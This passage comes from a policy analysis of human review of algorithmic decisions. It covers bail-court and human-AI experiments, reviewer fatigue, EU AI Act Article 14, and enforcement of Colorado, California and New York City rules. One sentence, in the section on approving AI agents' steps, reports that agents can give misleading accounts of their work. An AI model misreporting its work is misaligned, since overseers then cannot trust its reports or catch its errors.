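Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show with empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A housing authority that wanted its staff to check screening scores, for example, would have to show beforehand that staff catch wrongful refusals.

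Caseworkers deciding alone have never had to pass such a test, so the proposal could protect a bad human process from a better replacement. Someone who shares Huq's views could also accept the evidence that reviewers add nothing and decide to drop the reviewers instead of the algorithm. The choice depends partly on whether any reviewers do better than the system they check.

### Judges who could override a risk score

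Some of the best field evidence comes from bail courts, where judges can reject a recommendation for any reason and records show which released defendants missed court or were arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation, and facts that the algorithm ignored, such as details of the charges and signs of mental illness. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

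A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will usually see more misconduct, even if she judges risk perfectly. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. The judge had detained some of those people, so the researchers, like Kleinberg and colleagues, estimated their behavior from that of defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

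On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 percent did no better than they would have by overriding recommendations at random.

The other 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used, so their advantage probably came from information it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

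The better and worse judges had similar experience, demographics and politics, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A law that requires reviewers to be experienced therefore does not guarantee that they will be good reviewers.

Bail judges in that city may consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who mispredicts that risk makes a bad decision. Sentencing also serves other purposes. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) examined Virginia, which introduced risk scores for some felony sentences in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The scores influenced judges. In the researchers' 2019 draft, offenders who just qualified for a recommendation of leniency got sentences about 23 percent shorter than those who just missed it. But fewer than half of the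 people recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

One reason was that judges remained lenient with young defendants, whose age raises their risk scores. Had judges followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. It rose by 4. The judges disregarded advice that was useful for prediction, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and the score did not measure blame. The same discretion let judges treat white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores. Counting overrides is therefore not enough to determine whether reviewers are correcting errors, pursuing another legitimate goal or discriminating.

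### Experiments on people working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. For choices among fixed options, such as approving or refusing, that gap was 0.27.

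In one of these experiments, AI alone correctly identified fake hotel reviews 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with AI 69 percent, so people reviewing the AI's answers introduced more errors than they fixed. With photographs of birds, the AI scored 73 percent and people 81 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

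The AI in these experiments is now several generations old, so the averages are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern behind them is still useful. Adding a person helped when the person was more accurate than the AI and hurt when the person was less accurate. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, human review will reduce accuracy more often, unless the reviewer has information the system lacks.

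In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments gave people little chance to become good reviewers. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases without a practice round and never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included feedback on outcomes.

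With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations). Without it they did slightly worse (by 0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. Explanations may make people more willing to believe an AI, and feedback lets them learn whether they should. But no experiment in the set varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

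A radiologist can get this kind of feedback from a later biopsy, but a landlord or recruiter rarely gets it, because nobody learns whether a refused tenant would have paid or a rejected applicant would have done the job well.

The experiment most relevant to hiring laws is *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people recruited online screened résumés with help from a simulated AI. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, reports that participants without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates, but when the AI favored one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time. Professional recruiters might behave differently, but these participants adopted the kind of bias that an employer's human reviewer is supposed to catch.

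Neither the bail judges nor the résumé screeners were good at telling when the system was wrong. The judges were too quick to override it, and the screeners were too quick to follow it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias best explains the résumé screeners' behavior. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people also tend to anchor on the first answer they see. The form of the output also matters. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research on bail in which adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

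Workload can make review impossible for anyone. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims for tests and procedures that the company did not cover for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

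Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that the review came after treatment, so nobody went without care. Patients can still owe the bill, though. Comparing two codes may need little medical judgment, but a doctor cannot discover in 1.2 seconds that a clinic entered the wrong code or that a patient had an unusual reason for the test.

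Conscientious people also struggle when they have too little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked subject experts to check 82 AI-graded test answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or focusing on borderline grades, though the study did not establish that these methods caught more errors.

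Another cause is missing information. A reviewer who sees only what the software saw has little basis for disagreeing with it. The bail judges generally decided from the report before the hearing. The hearing was usually a video call of less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. Explanations of the software's output do not supply the missing information. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled, neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed performance.

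Reviewers can also have reasons to agree with the system. Overriding its advice leaves them solely to blame for a mistake, when they could otherwise have shared the blame. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing a person who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing a person who would not have reoffended. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Public pressure therefore made the judges agree more often without noticeably improving their decisions. Inside a company, the pressure may come from a quota or, as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege, from the threat of discipline.

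Reviewers may also stop trying if their work seems pointless. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months checking an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't see whether their corrections made any difference. A tool for filtering conversations made the work more interesting, but they still doubted that it mattered. The sample is small, but claims reviewers who never hear what happened after an override are in much the same position.

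Finally, people lose skills they don't use. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and her co-authors apply the idea to current AI, citing evidence of weaker critical thinking in tasks such as essay writing and programming. A similar effect on people who review benefits or insurance claims is plausible, but it is an inference. New employees may be affected most, because they may never have decided a case without a machine's recommendation.

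### Approving every step an AI agent takes

Laws on automated decisions are mostly written for a system that produces one output, which a person then accepts or rejects. An AI agent, however, takes many actions on its own to complete a task. Suppose a benefits agency uses one to process renewals, and each case takes 60 steps, such as opening records, matching wages, requesting documents and drafting a letter. An employee who had to approve every step in 100 cases a day would have 6,000 approvals to make, which would take more than eight hours at five seconds each.

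People who get constant requests for permission stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem Mitchell and her co-authors discuss as "approval fatigue." Slowing down approvals may not help, because an error may not be visible in any single step. If the agent opens the wage record of another person with the same name at step 9 of 52, it may carry out every later step competently using the wrong record. To notice the error, the employee must remember where every fact in the case came from while new information arrives faster than anyone can read it. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents sometimes cope by assuming that an agent will follow its plan, which is risky because agents can give misleading accounts of their work.

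Mitchell and her co-authors recommend fewer, better-placed interruptions, along with staff rotation, training in recognizing fatigue, and practice that preserves people's skills. In the example, the employee could examine each case once, before the agency cuts a benefit, with the original records open.

People can also set limits before the system runs and revise them after inspecting the results, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. The agency could bar the agent from reducing any benefit itself, or from using a wage record unless the date of birth matches. Such limits apply equally strictly throughout the day, but they prevent only the errors that somebody foresaw.

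### How many errors review on request can correct

When people have to ask for review, even a perfect reviewer can correct only the errors they appeal. The share of wrongful denials corrected equals the share appealed multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed.

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies claims from 2,000 patients. If 10 percent of them appeal and reviewers overturn 75 percent of those denials, the reviewers correct 150 errors, or 7.5 percent of the total. Perfect reviewers would correct only 200. If 30 percent of the patients appealed, the original reviewers would correct 450. In this example, making it easier to appeal helps far more than improving the reviewers.

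Real appeal rates are about this low. In 2024, the latest year in KFF's figures, Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied about 4.1 million requests for advance approval. Patients and their doctors appealed about 11.5 percent of the denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed about 81 percent of those. The plans therefore reversed, at least in part, about 93 of every 1,000 denials and left the other 907 in place. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part.

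People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 81 percent can't be read as the share of all denials that were wrong. In the invented example, suppose that only 1 percent of the 8,000 correctly denied patients appeal. Reviewers would see 80 sound denials and 200 wrongful ones. If they decided every appeal correctly, they would overturn 71 percent, although only 20 percent of the original denials were wrong. Plans may also reverse a denial because a doctor sends a missing document, or because paying costs less than contesting the appeal.

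The people who don't appeal could also have better cases than this suggests, since some are too ill or discouraged to act. Even if plans decided every appeal correctly, the KFF figures would allow for anywhere from 9 to 98 percent of all denials to be wrong, depending on how many of the 88.5 percent that nobody appealed were wrong. A regulator could have independent doctors decide a random sample of those unappealed cases again. With about 400 cases, it could estimate their error rate to within roughly five percentage points.

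The high reversal rate suggests that a second look can change results more often than the experiments imply. One likely reason is that an appeal brings in new evidence, such as a letter from the patient's doctor, and a person disputing the decision, while the résumé screeners had neither.

### What improves review

The résumé experiment is a good reason to show reviewers the evidence before the score, since people chose evenly across racial groups when they saw no recommendation. Green also discusses having people decide before they see an algorithm's output. Berger and colleagues add that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments has a well-documented record of outperforming either alone.

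In the earlier example, the recruiter and the program were wrong in only about one of every 82 cases on which they agreed, so a second person could concentrate on the 18 percent of applicants on whom they disagreed. The benefit will be smaller when both rely on the same faulty record. The method also saves less labor, because somebody still has to judge every case.

There is weaker support for requiring reviewers to be independent of the original decision-maker, because neither the bail study nor the meta-analysis tested this. The bail study better supports choosing reviewers by their results. A court or company could let reviewers who have outperformed the system override it freely, and require the others to get a second opinion.

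Reviewers who have only seconds per file need more time, but more time alone is probably not enough. A reviewer who spends an hour on a file with no more information than the software had may just add her own mistakes. Giving reviewers feedback on outcomes looks promising, though the evidence for it is so far only correlational.

Organizations can test how well reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. An insurer could take 50 old denials that independent doctors have judged wrong and mix copies of them into a reviewer's next 1,000 files. If she reversed 10 of the 50, her estimated catch rate would be 20 percent, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent. The insurer should also plant correct denials, because a reviewer who reversed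 every denial would catch every planted error.

Such a test mainly measures how well people review. Finding out whether it also makes them more careful would take a separate experiment. The test covers only the kinds of mistakes its designers thought to plant. But it could provide the evidence Green wants agencies to have before they adopt a system, and repeating it would show whether reviewers' skills were declining.

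### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses several of these causes. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse it and stop the system. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

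Baum and Laux argue that overseeing an automated process differs from approving its every output, because an overseer has to be prepared to correct the process from outside. The same employee may have to do both, which they treat as a problem for the system's designers to solve.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring independent judgments in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Both see the system's answer first, so they may repeat its mistake.

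Faas, Kerstan and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over one's own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers power and knowledge well. It does much less about fatigue, quotas or boredom, and knowing about automation bias does not mean a reviewer can resist it. Mitchell and her co-authors similarly object that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do without considering whether they realistically can do it at each decision.

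The article also doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. A company could train its staff, install a stop button and keep good records, and its reviewers could still miss nine in ten wrongful refusals. Since the article requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, regulators could reasonably ask companies to prove this by testing reviewers with planted errors.

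## Who enforces the rules and what compliance looks like

A regulator can test a company's reviewers with planted errors only if the regulator knows that the company uses software and is willing to investigate. Likewise, the rights to notice, correction and review help people only if someone finds out when a company ignores them, an official or court acts on it, and either the person gets a remedy or the company receives a penalty that changes how it behaves.

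The software counted the Denver woman's fourteen months of experience as four, and she might get no help. If the employer never sends its notice, she will assume the refusal was an ordinary one. If she finds out and complains, the attorney general's office may be busy with bigger cases. Even if the office wins a penalty, the money goes to the state rather than to her.

The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose the rules cost an employer $40,000 a year to follow, and breaking them could bring a $500,000 penalty. If the employer has a 10 percent chance of getting caught in a given year, the expected penalty is $50,000, so compliance is cheaper. At 2 percent, the expected penalty is $10,000, and the penalty itself would have to exceed $2 million for compliance to be cheaper. Enforcement has to deter the companies that do this calculation, since many others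 obey the law without it.

### Colorado's single enforcer

The Colorado General Assembly made a violation of its 2026 act a deceptive trade practice. The attorney general can therefore demand documents, seek court orders and ask for civil penalties under the state's Consumer Protection Act, as in a false advertising case. That law generally caps penalties at $20,000 per violation and treats each affected consumer as a separate violation. An employer that failed to notify 500 applicants could in theory owe $10 million, though a court could impose far less. The Consumer Protection Act normally also lets district attorneys and injured consumers bring cases, but neither can do so to enforce the 2026 act.

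If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the office must send the company a notice and give it 60 days to fix the problem before suing. An employer that failed to send an explanation can still send it late. But if an employer should have interviewed someone for a job it has already filled, the attorney general could presumably decide that no cure is possible and sue at once.

A cure period makes sense when the rules are new, and a warning letter may get an applicant her explanation faster than a lawsuit would. But a company can ignore the act until a letter arrives and then comply at no extra cost. The act partly addresses this by letting the attorney general skip the cure period for knowing or repeated violations. Proving that a violation was knowing will be hard, though, if the company's lawyers had advised that the act didn't apply.

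The subsection that creates the cure period expires on January 1, 2030. It also requires the attorney general to report to legislators every January, starting in 2028, on how many cases the office filed and how many cure periods companies missed. Legislators will therefore get only two of these reports unless they extend the subsection, and neither will cover enforcement without a cure period.

The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the act would require an additional 0.4 of a full-time post. That is about 800 hours of work a year, and the department also has to write the rules. If an investigation took 200 hours, the new money would pay for four investigations. The department can also use its other consumer protection staff. Companies must keep compliance records for at least three years, but they don't have to send them to the state, so somebody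 has to suspect a violation before the department has reason to ask for them.

### Sharing fault in discrimination suits

A rejected applicant in Colorado can still sue for discrimination under existing state law. In such a suit, the 2026 act divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault. If a court awards a rental applicant $100,000 and finds the screening company 70 percent at fault and the landlord 30 percent, the screening company owes $70,000 and the landlord $30,000. The act does not make each of them liable for the whole amount unless existing law already does. Without such a law, the applicant would collect only $30,000 if the screening company were bankrupt.

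A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for, and the software materially influenced the decision. A landlord who uses a marketing tool to choose tenants therefore can't expect the tool's maker to share liability.

The act also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Without that rule, a large vendor could require small landlords to cover its legal costs and would then have less reason to test its software. Either company can still buy insurance. SafeRent's defense that it only scored applicants would largely fail under these provisions.

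### California's privacy agency

California has two enforcers. The attorney general can sue, and the California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy, can investigate companies and fine them through its own board. In August 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) announced that the board had ordered the data broker LocateSmarter to pay $116,490 and change its practices. The company had registered late and had demanded part of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out.

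| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | Generally $20,000 per violation | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
| Chance to fix the problem first | 60 days, until 2030 | Only if the enforcer chooses to allow it |
| Suits by individuals over these duties | No | No |
| Routine filings | None | Risk-assessment summaries |

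California's lack of a guaranteed cure period has already affected one company. PlayOn Sports, a sports technology company, had to pay $1.1 million even though it had begun fixing its opt-out problems before it learned of the agency's investigation, according to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations*. In Colorado, a company in that position would normally get 60 days to finish the fixes and might pay nothing.

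Settlements in these cases have required staff training and years of monitoring and reporting as well as payments, according to InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement*. *California Attorney General Secures Record CCPA Settlement* (Mushahwar and Wagner, 2026) reports that the attorney general's $2.75 million settlement with Disney, then the largest under the state's privacy act, requires compliance reports every 60 days.

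None of these cases tested the rules on automated decisions, which do not apply until January 2027. The closest is probably a $1.35 million fine against a retailer in September 2025, which LexBlog says was based partly on inadequate privacy disclosures to job applicants. By February 2026, the agency had brought only four actions under the general privacy act, so most businesses have had little reason to expect an action against them.

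California's main advantage in detecting violations is its filing requirement. CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* explains that businesses subject to the risk-assessment rules must send the agency a summary by April 1, 2028, and attest that they completed the assessments. The agency will then know of many companies worth examining without waiting for complaints. But a company that wrongly believes the rules don't apply to it won't file.

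### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Companies decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favorably scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

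The law doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad result, although discrimination law may. The law also doesn't give applicants a general right to a human decision. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation, but an employer has to provide an alternative only if another law requires one.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules define this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. If an employer gives a score 40 percent of the weight and an interview 35 percent, the law applies. If the employer swaps those weights, it normally doesn't. Colorado's test would probably cover the employer in both cases.

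For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students looked for the required postings in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell students. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent by email.

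These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that posts nothing may not use such software, may have decided that its software isn't covered, or may be hiding a bad audit. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but a job applicant could not check, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight the employer gives the software's output, which applicants can't see.

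Employers also have a financial reason not to post their audits. At $1,500 a day, the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a posted audit that shows unequal results could support a much costlier discrimination suit. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine fell below four-fifths. But auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

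City enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 through June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for a consulting firm that advises employers on bias audits, explains that the 32 came from published lists of companies that had posted audits. The department's review therefore left out employers that had posted nothing.

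The department otherwise relied on complaints, and the complaint system barely worked. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The department's guide also asks for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who received no notice has no way to know.

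In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the department had not received many complaints about the law. She added in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. The department received 206 complaints in 2024 under the Fair Workweek law, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Fair Workweek complaint statistics for recent years* (2025). That law protects fast-food and retail workers from sudden schedule changes, which they notice right away, unlike a hidden ranking.

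The department responded to the audit that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but an agency that waits for complaints and receives few would see no such evidence even if violations were common. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of posted audits. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

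Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. More investigators will help most if they examine employers that have posted nothing. The city could make that easier by requiring every large employer to file a short yearly statement naming the hiring software it uses and explaining any exemption it claims. Failing to file would be a violation that anyone could see. Colorado and California could adopt the same rule, since a missing notice will be just as ambiguous there.

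### Whether people should be able to sue

Supporters of a private right of action argue that a small public office can't pursue every violation, and that its priorities may change after an election. A lawsuit can also compensate the injured person and force a company to disclose how its system works. Opponents reply that defending against even a weak claim is expensive, so companies settle over paperwork errors that hurt nobody, and lawyers collect much of the settlement money.

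Both sides cite Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself, in a case about a teenager whose thumbprint Six Flags had taken for a season pass.

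The best evidence for private suits comes from comparing Illinois with Texas, which passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it. Illinois users sued Facebook over face recognition in 2015 and won a $650 million settlement. Texas brought its first case under its law in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, and settled for $1.4 billion two years later. Private plaintiffs acted seven years sooner, and many users received a few hundred dollars each, while the Texas money went to the state. But the Texas case shows that a public enforcer can win a very large settlement once it acts.

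The strongest evidence against allowing private suits is a case against White Castle, a hamburger chain whose workers scanned their fingerprints to use its computers. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers, a sum far out of proportion to a missing consent form. The next year the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company. At $1,000 each, 9,500 workers could recover $9.5 million. Most of the potential liability therefore came from how the law counted damages, which a legislature can change without barring private suits.

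Illinois is an imperfect guide to automated decisions, however, because an applicant may never learn that software scored her, whereas a worker knows that she has put her finger on a scanner. Private suits would therefore add little where employers keep their software secret, and public inspections and mandatory filings would still be necessary. Suits would help more once a person knows that a company has ignored her, for example by refusing to correct a record or to answer a request for review. Colorado could let people sue over those failures for one modest fixed payment per person, plus legal fees, and leave defective notices to the attorney general. That would give the woman in Denver a remedy without exposing an employer to a ruinous claim over a broken link in a notice.

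## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A federal court order from April 2026 bars Colorado's attorney general, the only official who can enforce the state's 2026 act, from enforcing it for now. The order came from a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Trump administration joined the suit as part of a wider effort to displace state AI laws. That effort has included a proposed statute, an executive order, conditions on federal money, litigation and an agency policy statement. Of these, only a statute could end rights to human review in every state at once, and Congress has not passed one.

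### The 2025 moratorium

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill. The ban covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, and defined those systems to include software whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision. So it would have applied to the rental case, even though a manager clicked to confirm the refusal. Until 2035, states could not have enforced a right like Colorado's, which applies only when software is involved, and the ban gave applicants no federal right in its place. States could still have enforced general laws that treat software like any other tool, such as most discrimination laws.

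The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that members of both parties and Republican governors had objected, citing child safety and states' rights. The vote overstates the opposition, because talks on a five-year version had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate supporter, voted to remove it. Supporters have since tried and failed to attach a ban to other bills that Congress had to pass.

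### What the December 2025 order can do

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, cannot preempt state law, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority only to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. A federal regulation can also displace a state law, but only if a statute gave the agency power to make it. No statute gives the president power over state AI laws, so the order can only direct federal officials in using powers they already have. The Supreme Court applied the same principle in 1952, when it held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order.

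Among other measures, the order had the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). To get a court to strike down a state law, the task force has to show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. A conflict with the order's policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation is not enough.

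The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the federal program that pays for broadband networks. These funds are the money left over once a state has paid for building the networks. A state can keep its AI law by giving up the money. It could also challenge the condition in court, because an agency needs authority from Congress to attach new terms to a grant.

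On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement about AI and accuracy. The proposed statement describes a law like Colorado's 2024 act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This is the ordinary rule of conflict preemption, but the FTC would still have to identify a federal scheme that the state law obstructs. A policy statement tells companies how an agency reads the law, and courts can disagree. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the provisions at the center of the proposal.

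The FTC objects that states may push companies to make software less accurate. Even if the FTC is correct, a right to human review looks safe from this objection, because a person who rereads a refused application and reaches a different answer does not change the software's output.

On March 20, 2026, the White House followed the order with a legislative framework, in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework's recommendations have no legal force, but they matter because the administration is acknowledging that it needs a statute to create that standard.

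### xAI's suit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the 2024 act, which had not yet taken effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* describes six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. xAI argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Under this argument, a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force xAI to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views.

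The equal protection claim rested partly on the act's exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado was itself writing discrimination into law. xAI (2026) also used Colorado officials' own doubts about the act against the state, pointing out that Weiser, the defendant, had joined the governor in May 2025 in asking legislators to delay it until January 2027.

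The federal government joined the case on April 24, and the judge approved its intervention the same day. A civil rights statute lets the government enter any equal protection case that the U.S. attorney general certifies is of general public importance. This was the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under the December order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The government argued that companies facing liability for unequal results would adjust their systems by race or sex, so a law against discrimination would produce "demographic-conscious use of AI". The administration makes the same argument against disparate impact liability in federal law.

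Colorado replaced the act three weeks later, before any court had ruled on these claims. The new act drops the provisions that the equal protection claims mainly challenged, which were the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exemption for diversity programs. It does let applicants correct information such as their work history, but that gives employers no reason to adjust anyone's score by race.

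To continue its lawsuit, xAI would have to amend its complaint and explain how the new act harms it. That may be difficult, because xAI could probably bring its chatbot, Grok, within the act's exclusion for general chatbots.

### Whether Colorado can enforce its new act

The federal government and the parties had asked the court to suspend the case while Colorado rewrote its law. Under the court's order of April 27, the attorney general "shall not initiate enforcement" over the 2024 act "or any legislation replacing or amending" it "enacted during this legislative session". The order also bars new investigations. The Colorado Department of Law confirms that the legislature passed the replacement in its 2026 session, so the order covers the new act. The protection applies to violations by every employer, landlord and lender in the state, because nothing in the wording limits it to xAI.

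The suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a motion for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement while a case continues. xAI must file that motion within 28 days of the final rules. For example, if the department adopted its rules on December 21, 2026, xAI would have until January 18, 2027, to file. If the judge then ruled on April 15, the suspension would end on April 29.

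Read literally, the order also bars some cases rather than only postponing them, because it depends on when the violation occurred. The attorney general could act only on violations after April 29, unless the court had granted the injunction or changed its order. If an employer ignored an applicant's request for review in March, the attorney general could not act on it even in May.

xAI's deadline is somewhat uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) read the order as starting the 28 days either when the state issued final rules or when legislators passed a replacement. On that reading, xAI's deadline passed in June. But the order's wording, "final adoption of rulemaking", fits the later date better, and the parties have acted accordingly. By mid-November xAI had filed neither the motion nor an amended complaint, and nobody had objected.

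Weiser's office has continued to prepare for January. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives January 1, 2027, as the act's effective date. That date still holds because the order stops enforcement but leaves companies' duties in place. In a letter accompanying the October draft rules, which Crenshaw quotes, the office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, though it cannot pursue those violations until the suspension ends.

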